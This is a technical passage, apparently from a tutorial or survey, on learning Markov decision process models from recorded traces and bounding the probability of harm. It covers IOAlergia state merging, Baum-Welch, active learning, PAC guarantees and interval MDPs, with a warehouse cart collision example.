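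If an action was never taken after one of the histories, the comparison for that action passes automatically. Suppose drivers always slowed down after one history and always kept going after another. The test has nothing to compare, so the histories merge, and the resulting state has plenty of data on both actions. The learner has assumed that the two histories are equivalent, and the merged counts no longer show that each history had data on only one action. An analyst can keep this visible by storing, for each learned state, the counts from each history that went into it. If all the data on "go" comes from one history, the model's figure for "go" after the others is a guess.

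### How ε affects the number of states

A smaller ε gives a smaller model because it widens the intervals, which then overlap more often, so more histories merge. This lowers the chance of keeping apart two histories that belong to the same state. Each interval fails with probability at most ε, so a single comparison wrongly separates two equal frequencies with probability at most 2ε.

| ε | Limit for 100 and 50 visits | Visits to each history needed to separate an observed gap of 0.08 |
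|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 217 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 434 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 1,153 |
| 0.002 | 0.45 | 2,159 |

The dangerous merge happens at every permitted value of ε. The parameter ε also controls the error that is less serious for safety, which is keeping equal histories apart. It does not limit the probability of merging different histories, and such a merge can hide a risk.

A large ε can also cause errors. *Learning an MDP with IOAlergia*, a worked example in the documentation of the Python library Jajapy, uses a small grid on which a robot tries to reach a goal and may slip. With ε = 0.5 and 1,000 sequences of 10 observations, IOAlergia returned a model with 60 states, although the true model has 17. In the learned model, the highest probability of reaching the goal within five steps was 0.77 instead of 0.72. Within three steps, it was 0.11 instead of 0.05, more than double the true value.

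### Selecting ε with a score

Mao and colleagues select ε automatically. They run IOAlergia with several values and give each learned model a score called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = log P(data | model) − ½ · K · log N.

The first term rewards models that make the recorded data probable, and the second penalises larger models. N is the number of symbols in the data, and K is the number of states times the number of actions times the number of labels. A golden-section search looks for the ε with the highest score by repeatedly narrowing an interval around the best value found so far.

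The score would also favour the dangerous merge. Giving the two encounters separate collision risks raises the log-probability of the data by only 1.9. It requires two extra states, because the model needs a second copy of "clear" to remember that the first encounter has happened. With two actions and four labels, these add 16 to K. In a log of 1,000 symbols, the penalty is therefore

½ × 16 × ln 1,000 = 55.

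If the frequencies stayed the same, the log would have to be about 45 times as long for the larger model to score better. The penalty is so large partly because K includes transitions that can never happen. Even if K counted only the three new free probabilities, the penalty would be about 10, still far more than 1.9.

BIC measures how well a model fits the log as a whole, so it gives a difference in collision risk no more weight than an equally rare but harmless difference. The ε it selects is a reasonable starting point, but a safety analyst should also learn models at larger values of ε and check whether the probability of harm changes.

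### The slot-machine experiments

Mao and colleagues tested IOAlergia on simulated slot machines with three reels and five symbols. The player chooses which reel to spin next, and the prize depends on the final combination. The data came from a program that chose actions at random.

With four spins, the true model has 437 states. From 23,246 sequences, IOAlergia built a tree of 48,373 nodes and merged it into 437 states. With only 5,832 sequences, it found 436. The BIC score was best for every ε between about 0.002 and 0.155, so the exact choice within that range made no difference. With ten spins, the true model has 1,727 states, and IOAlergia found the same number from 72,250 sequences.

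This experiment was an easy test for IOAlergia, because the label of each state contains the symbols on the reels and the number of spins so far, which is everything that matters for the rest of the game. A program that merged all nodes with the same label would have found the same states. There were no hidden states, so the results show only that IOAlergia doesn't split states needlessly in a model of this size.

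A second machine did have hidden states. Its middle reel carried two kinds of bar that looked the same but affected the other reels differently. The true model for four spins now had 510 states, but IOAlergia still returned 437, and increasing the data from 5,794 sequences to 46,308 did not change that number. The method has no guarantee in this case because the same history can lead to either kind of bar, so the machine is not a deterministic labelled MDP.

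The consequences were serious in some situations. With bars on the first two reels and the third not yet spun, the true model gives a probability of up to 0.30 that the next spin produces a third bar. The learned model gave 0.07. The published settings of the machine explain the difference. If the first reel already shows a bar, nine out of ten bars on the middle reel are of the kind that leads to a third bar with probability 0.05, and one is of the kind that leads to it with probability 0.30. The average is

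0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075.

So the learner found roughly the right average probability for an observer who can't tell the bars apart, but missed the situation in which the probability is four times as high. This is abstraction error. If a system's "near" label hid two such states, the learned model would average out a rare, very dangerous situation.

With enough data, the learned models still closely matched the highest and lowest probabilities of winning each prize, and the highest expected winnings, so their flaws were hard to see from these overall figures. They were much worse at choosing the best next action, although usually still better than random choice.

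### Learning with a chosen number of hidden states

Baum-Welch learning drops the requirement that a history determines the state. The analyst chooses the number of states in advance, and the algorithm looks for probabilities that make the recorded labels as likely as possible, given the recorded actions. The method dates from the 1970s, and *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (Bacci, Ingólfsdóttir and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to MDPs.

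It starts from a guess, usually random probabilities, and repeats two steps:

1. For each position in each trace, calculate how likely the system was to be in each hidden state, given the whole trace. This combines the probability of the labels up to that point with the probability of the labels after it.
2. Use these probabilities as fractional counts. The new probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, with a given label, is the expected number of such moves divided by the expected number of times a was taken in s.

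No repetition lowers the likelihood of the data, and the algorithm stops when the improvement becomes very small.

Suppose the analyst believes that people near the cart are either careless or careful. The first guess is that the two kinds are equally common, with collision risks of 0.10 and 0.02. The log contains 100 separate encounters and 12 collisions. Under the guess, a collision involved a careless person with probability

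0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 83%,

and a safe encounter did so with probability 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.98) = 48%. The expected counts for careless people are therefore 10 collisions in 52 encounters, which gives a new risk of 19%. For careful people, they are 2 collisions in 48 encounters, or 4%.

The new model matches the overall rate of 12%, and further repetitions don't change it. But if each person appears only once and nothing else distinguishes the two kinds, the log contains no evidence for separate rates of 19% and 4%. A starting guess with equal risks would have ended with 12% for both and made the data just as likely. Traces in which the cart meets the same person several times would help, because earlier outcomes would then help predict later ones.

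The result can also depend on the starting guess because the algorithm may stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit although a very different model would be better (Reynouard, 2023, *On learning stochastic models*). The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several random guesses and keep the model that does best on test traces.

A transition that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because its fractional count is zero in every repetition. This is useful for transitions that an engineer can rule out. But if the starting model comes from IOAlergia, as Bacci and colleagues suggest it can, any transition missing from the log also stays at zero. Giving such transitions a small positive probability at the start avoids this.

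### How Baum-Welch compares with merging

Bacci and colleagues compared IOAlergia and Baum-Welch on a small grid world, using 1,000 sequences of length 10. IOAlergia, with ε = 0.05, returned a model with 10 states, and Baum-Welch started from a random model with 9. The geometric mean probability of a training sequence was 1.5% under the true model, 0.7% under the Baum-Welch model and about one in a million under IOAlergia's model, which also assigned zero probability to some of the test sequences. IOAlergia was designed for deterministic labelled MDPs, and the grid is one, but the log was too short for the merging test.

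Baum-Welch is sensitive to the number of states. In another experiment, Bacci and colleagues learned Markov chains from 10,000 sequences and measured how far each learned chain's probabilities were from the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match. The error was 0.086 with nine states, 0.001 with eleven or twelve, and 0.155 with thirteen. They suggest that models with too many states overfit to accidents of the training data, or that parts of the model hardly move from their random starting values. Differences between random starts may also have contributed.

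The method is also slow. Bacci and colleagues found IOAlergia orders of magnitude faster in every experiment. Reynouard learned a four-by-four grid world with 28 states from 10,000 traces, starting with the correct number of states. The learned probabilities were accurate, with a maximum probability of reaching the goal within seven steps of 0.692, compared with the true value of 0.687. But 200 repetitions took more than four hours. By comparison, IOAlergia took about 30 seconds for each value of ε to learn the four-spin slot machine from 23,246 sequences.

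### Adding scores and engineering knowledge

AALpy, a Python library by von Berg and Aichernig, keeps the prefix tree and the red and blue nodes. It lets the user replace the test for whether two nodes are compatible, and write another function that scores each possible merge. The program then makes the merge with the highest score, whereas the 2012 version of IOAlergia does not rank compatible merges.

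One way to score merges, called evidence-driven state merging, is to count the comparisons each has passed. A merge that passed 40 comparisons then takes precedence over one that passed only because there was little to compare.

Von Berg and Aichernig tried several variants on a simulated car alarm. The car can be locked or unlocked, and its door can be open or closed. The alarm sounds if somebody opens the door while the car is locked. In the faulty version, the system fails to register the door being shut 10% of the time when the car is locked. They used 200 traces of 10 to 20 randomly chosen actions each, with ε set to 0.05.

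| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| IOAlergia | merged too much; one state off |
| IOAlergia, tested on merged counts | no improvement |
| IOAlergia with evidence scores | closer, but still mixed up lock and door positions |
| evidence scores and merged counts together | one mistake |
| IOAlergia with a rule about lock and door | the same single mistake |
| a method that treats rare outcomes as noise | the correct alarm, without the fault |

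The rule in the fifth row comes from engineering knowledge. A history shows how often somebody has operated the lock and the door, and therefore which position each is in. Von Berg and Aichernig prevented the program from merging two histories if the positions differed. This rule alone was as effective as the two statistical changes together.

A safety analyst would care most about the remaining mistake. Both of the best variants merged the armed state in which the fault had occurred with the one in which the alarm worked properly, so the resulting model contains less information about how to reproduce the fault. The method in the last row treated rare departures from the usual response as recording errors, so it removed the fault entirely and learned a perfect model of the alarm as designed. Methods that make this assumption are unsuitable for finding rare failures.

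This comparison used one small system and one dataset, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. With enough data, all the variants based on IOAlergia can learn the faulty alarm correctly.

### When each method suits

IOAlergia suits problems where the log is long, the labels contain most of the relevant information, the operators tried every relevant action many times after each important history, and the number of states is unknown. It is fast enough to run with many values of ε. It is a poor choice for short logs, because the test accepts almost any merge when counts are small, and for systems where the same history can lead to different hidden states.

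Baum-Welch suits a short log or a system with real hidden variation, if an engineer can suggest a plausible number of states and there is time for many random starts. Reynouard recommends it for learning MDPs whenever the analyst can't interact with the system, but that advice is too general for safety work. His tests gave the algorithm the correct number of states, which an analyst with only a log rarely knows. Also, two models that fit the log equally well may give different probabilities of harm.

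The approach in AALpy suits cases where someone knows the system well enough to say which histories must not be merged. For the cart, a rule could forbid merging histories that contain an encounter with histories that don't. The learner would then keep the two "near" states separate from the first trace, instead of needing thousands of traces to distinguish them.

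## How many traces are needed when the states must be learned

When an analyst knows the states, the typical error of an estimated probability is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to the state. A learner that must find the states can also err by merging histories that lead to different states. Researchers have proved two kinds of guarantee for such learners.

The weaker guarantee is identification in the limit, which means that, with probability 1, the learner eventually finds the correct states and keeps them as the log grows. But the log doesn't show whether this has happened yet, and a method that is wrong for the first billion traces can still meet this guarantee. A PAC bound is more useful because it gives a number of traces after which the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

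### Right in the limit

IOAlergia, the merging algorithm, has a guarantee of the weaker kind. Mao and colleagues proved it in 2016 under these conditions:

- The system is a deterministic labelled MDP, and every action is possible in every state.
- The runs are independent, and recording stops with the same probability after every step.
- A random scheduler chooses the actions, with equal probability for each.
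- The analyst lowers the test parameter ε as the log grows, setting it to 1/N^r for N traces.

If r is greater than 2, then with probability 1 the learned model has the right structure for all but finitely many N. The structure consists of the states, their labels and the possible transitions, without the probabilities. It is right if it matches the structure of the true model after behaviourally equivalent states are merged. If r is from 1 to 2, the probability that the structure is right still tends to 1, but wrong structures may keep turning up, more and more rarely, as the log grows.

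Another theorem shows that, for every property in linear temporal logic, the minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies converge to their true values, again with probability 1 if r is greater than 2. This includes the minimum and maximum harm probabilities. The speed of convergence can differ between properties.

Mao and colleagues also allow other ways of collecting data, but all of them must keep supplying observations of every action in every state.

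### Why the structure comes first

The proof has to rule out two mistakes, splitting one state into several and merging different states.

A test comparing two equal probabilities wrongly finds them different with probability at most 2ε. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019), in _L*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)_, give the counting argument for a related algorithm that uses the same test. The number of comparisons grows at most in proportion to N, so the probability of any wrong result at log size N is at most a constant times N × 1/N^r. If r is greater than 2, these probabilities have a finite sum over all N, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, wrong results occur at only finitely many log sizes, with probability 1. At r = 2, the bounds sum to a constant times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so the argument fails.

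Wrong merges stop because the test tolerates smaller differences as N grows. Any history that can occur has a fixed positive probability, so its visits grow in proportion to N, and the largest difference the test tolerates shrinks roughly like √(ln N / N). Once this tolerance falls below half the smallest gap between two different probabilities in the system, the test reliably tells them apart. Only finitely many histories matter, because one short route to each state and the steps that follow it are enough.

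Once the structure is right, each estimated transition probability converges to the true one by the law of large numbers. The harm probability changes smoothly with the transition probabilities as long as none of them switches between zero and a positive value. Raising a probability even slightly above zero can change the harm probability a lot, as with the parked cart that might roll into somebody. With the right structure, every possible transition eventually appears in the log and no impossible one does, so the estimated harm probability converges too.

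The estimates also converge when the structure is wrong, but they may converge to wrong answers. Suppose people learn from their first encounter with the cart, so the collision risk of "go" is 10% the first time and 2% afterwards, and the drivers always choose "go". If a learner merges the two "near" states, the collision risk in the merged state settles at 8.5%. The model then gives a probability of 0.38% that the cart first passes somebody safely and collides later in the same run. The true probability is 0.09%. More traces will not change the 0.38% unless they lead the learner to separate the two states.

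### The price of a small ε

The stronger theorem requires a very small ε, which makes the test accept more merges. In the original warehouse, separating an observed gap of 0.08 between first and second encounters takes this many traces:

| ε for a log of N traces | Traces needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05, whatever N is | 18,000 |
| 1/N | 57,000 |
| 1/N^r, with r just above 2 | 117,000 |

Mao and colleagues warn that the smallest values can lead to a serious underestimate of the number of states when data are limited. They suggest that an analyst may prefer 1/N in practice, which has a weaker guarantee but a lower risk of producing an over-simplified model.

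Their experiments support an even larger ε. They used two slot machines, with 103 and 161 states, and measured log size in recorded symbols. When they set ε to 10,000 divided by the number of symbols, the learned models had too few states at almost every log size. At a million symbols, the models were most accurate on most properties with ε between about 0.5 and 1.5, where they had between one and ten times the true number of states. A model with too many states can still behave exactly like the true one, which is usually impossible for a model with too few.

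The same experiments show that a model learned from a particular log may be inaccurate despite a guarantee in the limit. On the larger machine, the best player can keep the game going for at least nine steps with probability 0.5. In the models learned from 320,000 symbols, this probability is still above 0.9, probably because maximizing it selects actions that happened to turn out well in rarely visited states.

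### Nearly right after a stated number of traces

A PAC bound needs a measure of how far the learned model is from the true one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to a run. For systems that run forever, it is almost always infinite, because even a tiny error in one transition probability eventually shows up in the frequencies of an endless run. Mao and colleagues give this as one reason they prove only convergence in the limit.

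The divergence is usable for runs that end. Ron and colleagues proved a PAC bound in 1995 for probabilistic automata without loops, and Clark and Thollard extended the approach to automata with loops in 2004. Their bound depends on how much the states differ.

A complete continuation is everything the log records from a given state to the end of the run. Each state assigns a probability to every complete continuation, and the distance between two states is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same one. The distinguishability μ of the automaton is the smallest distance between any two of its states.

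In the warehouse where people learn, the continuation "collision" has probability 0.10 from the "near" state of a first encounter and 0.02 from the "near" state of a later encounter, so the distance between these states is 0.08. The two "clear" states, before and after the first encounter, are best separated by the continuation "near, collision", which has probability 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 from the first and 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004 from the second. Their distance is 0.016, which is also μ for this cart. This is five times smaller than the distance between the "near" states because the cart meets somebody in only one run in five.

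The number of visits needed to detect a gap of μ grows as 1/μ². With the Hoeffding test at ε = 0.05, comparing whole continuations would take about 28,800 visits to each "clear" state to separate an observed gap of 0.016. IOAlergia needs fewer because it compares frequencies one step at a time. It needs 1,153 uses of "go" in each "near" state to separate 0.10 from 0.02, which takes about 5,800 visits to each "clear" state.

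Clark and Thollard proved that their algorithm brings the KL divergence below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using a number of runs polynomial in 1/μ, the number of states, the number of symbols, the expected length of a run, 1/ε and 1/δ. The user must supply bounds on several of these quantities, including μ, which they can only guess when the system is unknown.

If the divergence is at most ε, the error in any event's probability is at most √(ε/2). To get the probability of a collision right to within 0.1 percentage points, the analyst needs an ε of 0.000002. Together with the other factors, such a small ε makes the theoretical sample size very large. In 2008, Castro and Gavaldà presented a variant that adapts to the data and does not need μ as an input. In their preliminary experiments, it identified automata with 8 to 10 states from a few hundred runs, far fewer than the theoretical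 sample size.

These automata have no actions. An analyst can apply the results to an MDP by treating each action and label as a symbol, but the model and μ then both include the behaviour policy. If drivers choose "go" in only 5% of encounters, the continuation "go, collision" has probability 0.005 at a first encounter and 0.001 later, so the gap falls from 0.08 to 0.004. Poor coverage therefore makes it harder to find the states as well as to estimate their risks.

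### Why no method is fast on every system

Kearns and colleagues showed in 1994 that no efficient algorithm can learn all probabilistic automata from a number of traces bounded only by the number of states, unless the noisy parity problem can be solved efficiently. Most researchers doubt that it can.

Suppose a cart passes 30 sensors, each of which reads 0 or 1 at random. A software fault depends on an unknown subset of these sensors, which the learner must find. If an odd number of the sensors in the subset read 1, the brakes fail with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1.

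A small automaton with about 60 states can describe this system, because it only has to track how many sensors the cart has passed and whether the count of relevant 1s so far is odd or even. But if a learner looks at any group of sensors that leaves out a relevant one, it will find that the brakes fail half the time whatever those sensors read, so it can't work out the subset piece by piece.

Two states with opposite parity and m sensors still ahead differ by 0.8/2^m in the probability of any complete continuation. With 30 sensors ahead, this is less than one in a billion. Clark and Thollard's bound accounts for this because it grows with 1/μ. A merging algorithm with a realistic log would have almost no repeated histories to compare, so it would merge the odd and even states and estimate a brake failure rate of about 50%.

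The computation is the hard part, since the log can be short. A computer could count how often each possible subset's parity predicts the outcome correctly. The true subset's parity is right 90% of the time, and any other's is right 50% of the time. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 320 traces are enough to identify the true subset among all 2^30 with roughly 99% probability. With 100 sensors, 930 traces would be enough, but no computer could check all 2^100 subsets. An engineer who knew from the source code which sensors the brakes depend on would not need to search.

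Such systems are artificial, and most real faults probably have some effect on simpler statistics. But the result explains why every efficient method needs an assumption like distinguishability, and why an analyst can't infer from a small learned model that the system has no more states than the model.

### Regular decision processes

The regular decision process, a model from reinforcement learning, is closely related to the deterministic labelled MDP. Its next observation and reward depend on the past only through the state of a finite automaton. Each action and observation updates this state, which summarises the history, for example by recording whether the cart has already met somebody.

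In 2023, Cipollone and colleagues published RegORL, an algorithm that learns a policy for such a process from recorded runs alone. It first recovers the automaton by merging histories, then adds the automaton's state to each record. Any offline learning method for ordinary MDPs can then use the data.

Cipollone and colleagues' bound on the number of runs has a part for each stage. Recovering the automaton takes more runs if its states are hard to distinguish under the behaviour policy, or if the policy rarely visits one of them. Learning a good policy then depends on a concentrability coefficient like C, computed over the automaton's states. Two logs with the same coverage of the label "near" can therefore differ greatly in usefulness if one contains "go" only at first encounters. They also prove a lower bound on the data any algorithm needs.

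Follow-up work by Deb and colleagues in 2024 removes the dependence on this form of distinguishability by comparing histories through patterns instead of exact continuations. Suppose the log also records which of 16 floor tiles the cart is on, and the tile is random. The continuation "collision on tile 7" then separates the two "near" states by only 0.08/16 = 0.005, but the pattern "a collision next, on any tile" still separates them by 0.08. Such patterns can greatly reduce the data needed, but only if the chosen set includes one that separates the states. A safety analyst should include patterns that end in harm.

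### What choosing the actions buys

An active learner can collect data where its model is most uncertain. Chen and Nielsen (2012) added active learning to IOAlergia in *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes for System Verification*. Their program keeps a distribution over the transition probabilities at each node of the prefix tree. At each step, it takes the action with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, giving less weight to reductions at later nodes.

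Chen and Nielsen tested active learning on a slot machine with four spins, starting from 1,600 sequences with random actions. Models learned from 3,000 actively chosen sequences predicted new runs about as well as models learned from 6,400 random ones, so choosing the actions roughly halved the data needed. Active learning also did better than random actions on machines with six and eight spins, but they tested no other kind of system.

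Tappler and colleagues based another active learner on L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning automata by asking questions. Their version queries the system by running it. It repeats histories that have occurred too rarely, and steers the system towards randomly chosen states of its current model to look for outputs that the model rules out. If it has too little data on an action, it directs that transition to a special state labelled "chaos" instead of estimating where it leads.

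_L*-based learning of Markov decision processes_ (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2021) compared this learner with IOAlergia on data of equal total length. IOAlergia received traces whose actions were chosen at random. The figures are averages over ten repetitions, and the probabilities are maxima over all policies.

| System and true number of states | Outputs recorded | States found: active / IOAlergia | True probability | Active | IOAlergia |
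|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small grid, 35 | 2.1 million | 35 / 20 | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.211 |
| large grid, 72 | 3.0 million | 72 / 33 | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.023 |
| agreement protocol, 272 | 0.8 million | 164 / 94 | 0.333 | 0.398 | 0.533 |
| slot machine, 109 | 30.5 million | 110 / 98 | 0.250 | 0.275 | 0.418 |

On the grids, the probability is of a robot reaching its goal within 11 or 14 steps. For the protocol, it is the probability of finishing before a counter reaches 5, and for the slot machine, of keeping the game going for nine steps.

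IOAlergia did worst on the grids, where the robot sees only the type of ground beneath it and many places look alike. Its traces also averaged only about eight steps, so few random walks can have reached the goal. A log from operators trying to reach the goal would cover the route there much better, though it might contain few alternatives.

The active learner also improved more with additional data. On the slot machine, Tappler and colleagues measured the distance between the learned and true models, where 0 is a perfect match. Increasing the data from 6.3 million to 30.5 million outputs reduced this distance from 0.170 to 0.062 for the active learner, but only from 0.285 to 0.260 for IOAlergia.

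The protocol shows that a learned model can miss a rare safety failure. Two processes use random coin flips to agree on a value, and under the worst policy they finish without agreement with probability 0.107. Both learners estimated this probability as zero in all ten repetitions. The failure takes many steps to develop, and its probability within 40 steps is only 0.0017 even under the worst policy. The active learner looks for gaps in its model, but nothing directs it towards a rare failure it has never seen.

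Part of the active learner's advantage may come from the settings. IOAlergia used an ε of 10,000 divided by the number of outputs, or about 0.003 on the large grid, while the active learner used 0.05 throughout. With the smaller value, the test needs about 1.7 times as many visits to detect the same difference. A larger ε might have given IOAlergia more states and better results, but the smaller ε alone seems unlikely to explain why it estimated a probability of 0.935 as 0.023.

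The choice of traces does not explain the whole advantage either. When Tappler and colleagues gave IOAlergia the traces that the active learner had chosen, it often learned less accurate models than it did from random traces. An analyst therefore can't assume that a passive method will do well on a log produced by an active learner.

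## Bounding the error in the probability of harm

Once an engineer or a merging algorithm has fixed the states, an analyst can compute the harm probability from the estimated transition probabilities. Each estimate is slightly wrong, and a run can take the same transition many times. A bound on the harm probability must therefore account for the errors at every step of the run.

### Adding up the error over the steps

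The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of next states. It is half the summed error in the Weissman bound. If the distance between the learned and the true distribution is at most ε for every state and action, then for any policy, the learned probability of harm within H steps is wrong by at most H × ε. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the simulation lemma.

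To prove it, imagine the real system and the model running side by side from the same starting state under the same policy:

1. While their histories agree, the policy chooses the same action in both (if it tosses a coin, both use the same toss).
2. The two distributions over next states overlap by at least 1 − ε. One can therefore draw the two next states jointly, so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε.
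3. The probability that the runs first part at any given step is at most ε, so the probability that they part within H steps is at most Hε.
4. If they never part, either both runs end in harm or neither does. The two harm probabilities therefore differ by at most Hε.

Because this holds for every policy, the minimum and maximum harm probabilities are also off by at most Hε. No general bound can be much better, because if a system is perfectly safe and the model gives it a probability ε of harm at each step, the model's probability of harm within H steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^H, which is close to Hε when Hε is small.

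The lemma is expensive to use. To get the probability of harm within 100 steps right to within 0.01, an analyst needs an ε of 0.0001. Even with only two possible next states, at a failure probability of 5%, the Weissman bound then asks for

ln(40) / (2 × 0.0001²) = 1.8 × 10⁸

visits to each state-action pair. The warehouse drivers slow down near people 12 times per 1,000 traces, so the log would have to contain about 15 billion traces. For harm over unlimited time, H is infinite and the lemma gives no bound at all.

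The cart needs far less data than this because its runs are short. The 1,000 traces in the log contain 1,465 decisions, or about 1.5 per run, whereas the lemma charges for 100. It also treats every parting of the two runs as if it turned a safe run into a harmful one. For a fixed policy, the exact error is

x̂ − x = Σ_s v(s) · Σ_s′ (P̂(s, s′) − P(s, s′)) · x̂(s′),

where x and x̂ are the true and learned harm probabilities from the start, v(s) is the expected number of visits to s in the real system, and x̂(s′) is the learned harm probability from s′. An error matters only if the system often visits the state and the next states differ in how dangerous they are.

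A driver who always slows down has 0.249 encounters per run on average. If the model gives "slow" a collision risk of 3% instead of 2%, the learned harm probability is too high by

0.249 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.0074) = 0.25 percentage points.

If the 0.2 chance of meeting somebody were known exactly, an error of 4 percentage points in the collision risk would keep the harm probability within one point. Hoeffding's inequality gives that precision after 1,153 visits. The formula is not a guarantee by itself, because v(s) is a property of the unknown system, but an analyst can use it to decide which transitions need more data.

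### Choosing the worst case inside the intervals

An interval MDP gives each transition probability its own range. It represents a family of MDPs, one for every way of choosing probabilities inside the intervals that add up to 1. If all the intervals contain the true values with probability at least 1 − δ, then with at least that probability the true MDP belongs to the family, and its probability of harm lies between the lowest and highest in the family.

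Robust value iteration computes these limits. For the highest harm probability of a given policy, it works as follows:

1. Give every unsafe state the value 1 and every other state the value 0.
2. For each state and the action taken there, start by giving every next state its lower limit.
3. Hand out the remaining probability, beginning with the next state that has the highest value. Raise it to its upper limit, go on to the next highest, and stop when the probabilities add up to 1.
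4. Replace the state's value by the average of the next states' values under these probabilities.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the values hardly change.

If the policy is not fixed, the analyst repeats steps 2 to 4 for every action and keeps the highest result to get an upper bound on the maximum probability of harm. Keeping the lowest result gives the smallest upper bound that a controller can guarantee. To get lower bounds, the analyst assigns the remaining probability in the opposite order.

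An example with three next states illustrates steps 2 and 3. Suppose that "go" in "clear" leads to "near" with probability 17.8–22.3%, to "done" with 77.7–82.2%, and directly to "collision" with 0–0.25%. The lower limits add up to 95.5%, which leaves 4.5 percentage points to assign. In the worst case, 0.25 points go to "collision" and the remaining 4.25 go to "near", which brings "near" to 22.05%. "Done" stays at its lower limit. The worst case can't put every dangerous transition at its upper limit, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

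The procedure may choose different probabilities on each visit to the same state. This can make the bound slightly too cautious for harm within a stated number of steps, but it makes no difference for harm over unlimited time, since one fixed choice per state is enough to reach the worst value.

### Twelve safe encounters, again

The drivers in the warehouse log slowed down near somebody 12 times without a collision. The estimated probability of harm when drivers always slow down is therefore 0, but the 95% upper limit on the collision risk is 22%.

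Take the 0.2 chance of meeting somebody as exact for now. The interval for "slow" leading to a collision is 0–22%, and the one for returning to "clear" is 78–100%. Since "collision" has the higher value, the worst case raises it to 22%. Each round of the iteration then updates

x(near) = 0.22 + 0.78 · x(clear)

x(clear) = 0.2 · x(near).

| Round | x(clear), starting from 0 | x(clear), starting from 1 |
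|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.40% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 5.09% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 5.19% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 5.21% | 5.3% |

Solving the two equations directly gives 0.044/0.844, or 5.2%. The log is therefore compatible with a harm probability of up to 5.2%, although the estimate is 0 and the true value is 0.50%.

The middle column approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives a limit that is too low and understates the danger. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) avoids this by also iterating from above, as in the last column. The answer always lies between the two sequences, so the analyst can safely stop once the gap between them is small enough. Before iterating from above, the analyst has to set "done" to 0, because a state that only leads to itself would otherwise keep the value 1. More generally, a policy may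 be able to stay forever within a group of safe states, and the algorithm then lowers their values to that of the most dangerous way out of the group.

The 0.2 is itself an estimate, from 244 encounters in 1,221 departures. If the two intervals share the 5% failure probability equally, the upper limits are 22.3% for meeting somebody and 26.5% for a collision, and

x(clear) = 0.223 × 0.265 / (1 − 0.223 × 0.735) = 7.1%.

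The limit for "slow" is based on only 12 visits, so it changes more than the other limit when its share of the failure probability changes. Giving "slow" 4.5% and the other interval 0.5% lowers the result to 6.4%.

| Calculation for always slowing down | Harm probability |
|---|---|
| point estimates | 0% |
| upper limit, with the 0.2 taken as exact | 5.2% |
| upper limit, both intervals, unequal shares | 6.4% |
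| upper limit, both intervals, equal shares | 7.1% |
| true value | 0.50% |

The same method with equal shares gives an upper limit of 4.0% for always choosing "go", which has 232 visits. "Go" therefore has the smaller upper limit of the two policies, though it is actually about five times as dangerous. An upper limit depends on how much data a policy has as well as how dangerous it is. For the maximum over all policies, three intervals must share the failure probability, and the upper limit is 7.8%, reached by slowing down every time.

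The limit for "slow" falls quickly with more data. If we treat the 0.2 as exact, 73 encounters without a collision would be enough to bring the harm probability below 1%.

### Better limits from the same samples

Statistical model checking tests a requirement by running a system many times and analysing the results statistically. Its tools can choose what to run next, whereas an analyst with an old log cannot, but the calculation after the runs works on counts from any source. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that their improvements also apply to a fixed batch of past data.

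An earlier method with a PAC guarantee for MDPs with unlimited time was unusable in practice. On a toy system with a single uncertain action, it needed more than a billion steps before it could change its first estimate. That method kept no model of the system. Ashok and colleagues instead count transitions and use Hoeffding's inequality to compute a lower limit on the probability of each one. To get an upper limit on the probability of reaching a target, they assign all the probability not covered by these lower limits to the target. To get a lower limit, they assign it to a state from which the target is unreachable.

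In their example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. Five samples happen to reach the target once and the dead end four times. If the bound may fail with probability 10%, the margin is 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.80 − 0.48 = 0.32 and the probability of reaching the target is at most 0.68. After 500 samples, the margin is below 0.05.

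This method also allows for unobserved next states by assigning the leftover probability to the worst possible state. If an engineer can list the possible next states, the leftover probability only has to go to the worst of those. Ashok and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps by giving their program the number of next states for each action, so that it could keep sampling until it had seen them all. The precision below is the width of the result's interval after 30 minutes, so 1 means that the program learned nothing.

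| System | States | Precision without the number of next states | Precision with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.009 | 0.0006 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.059 | 0.00007 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.171 | 0.009 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0.867 | 0 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 1 | 0.006 |

The precision was better than 0.1 for 6 of 16 test problems without the extra knowledge, and for all 16 with it. The program also needed a lower bound on the smallest possible transition probability, which is hard to justify for accidents. A reliable list of possible next states could help an analyst with a log more than a great many extra traces would.

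The program alternates between sampling and computing, and it could easily stop when the intervals look good by chance. To guard against this, it allows the first computation a failure probability of δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and so on, so the total never exceeds δ however long it runs. Confidence sequences serve the same purpose.

Meggendorfer and colleagues kept the interval MDP but replaced the confidence intervals from Hoeffding's inequality with narrower ones. They also stopped allocating failure probability to transitions that can't affect the answer. Together, these changes reduced the number of samples needed for a given precision by up to a factor of 100, with practically no extra computing time.

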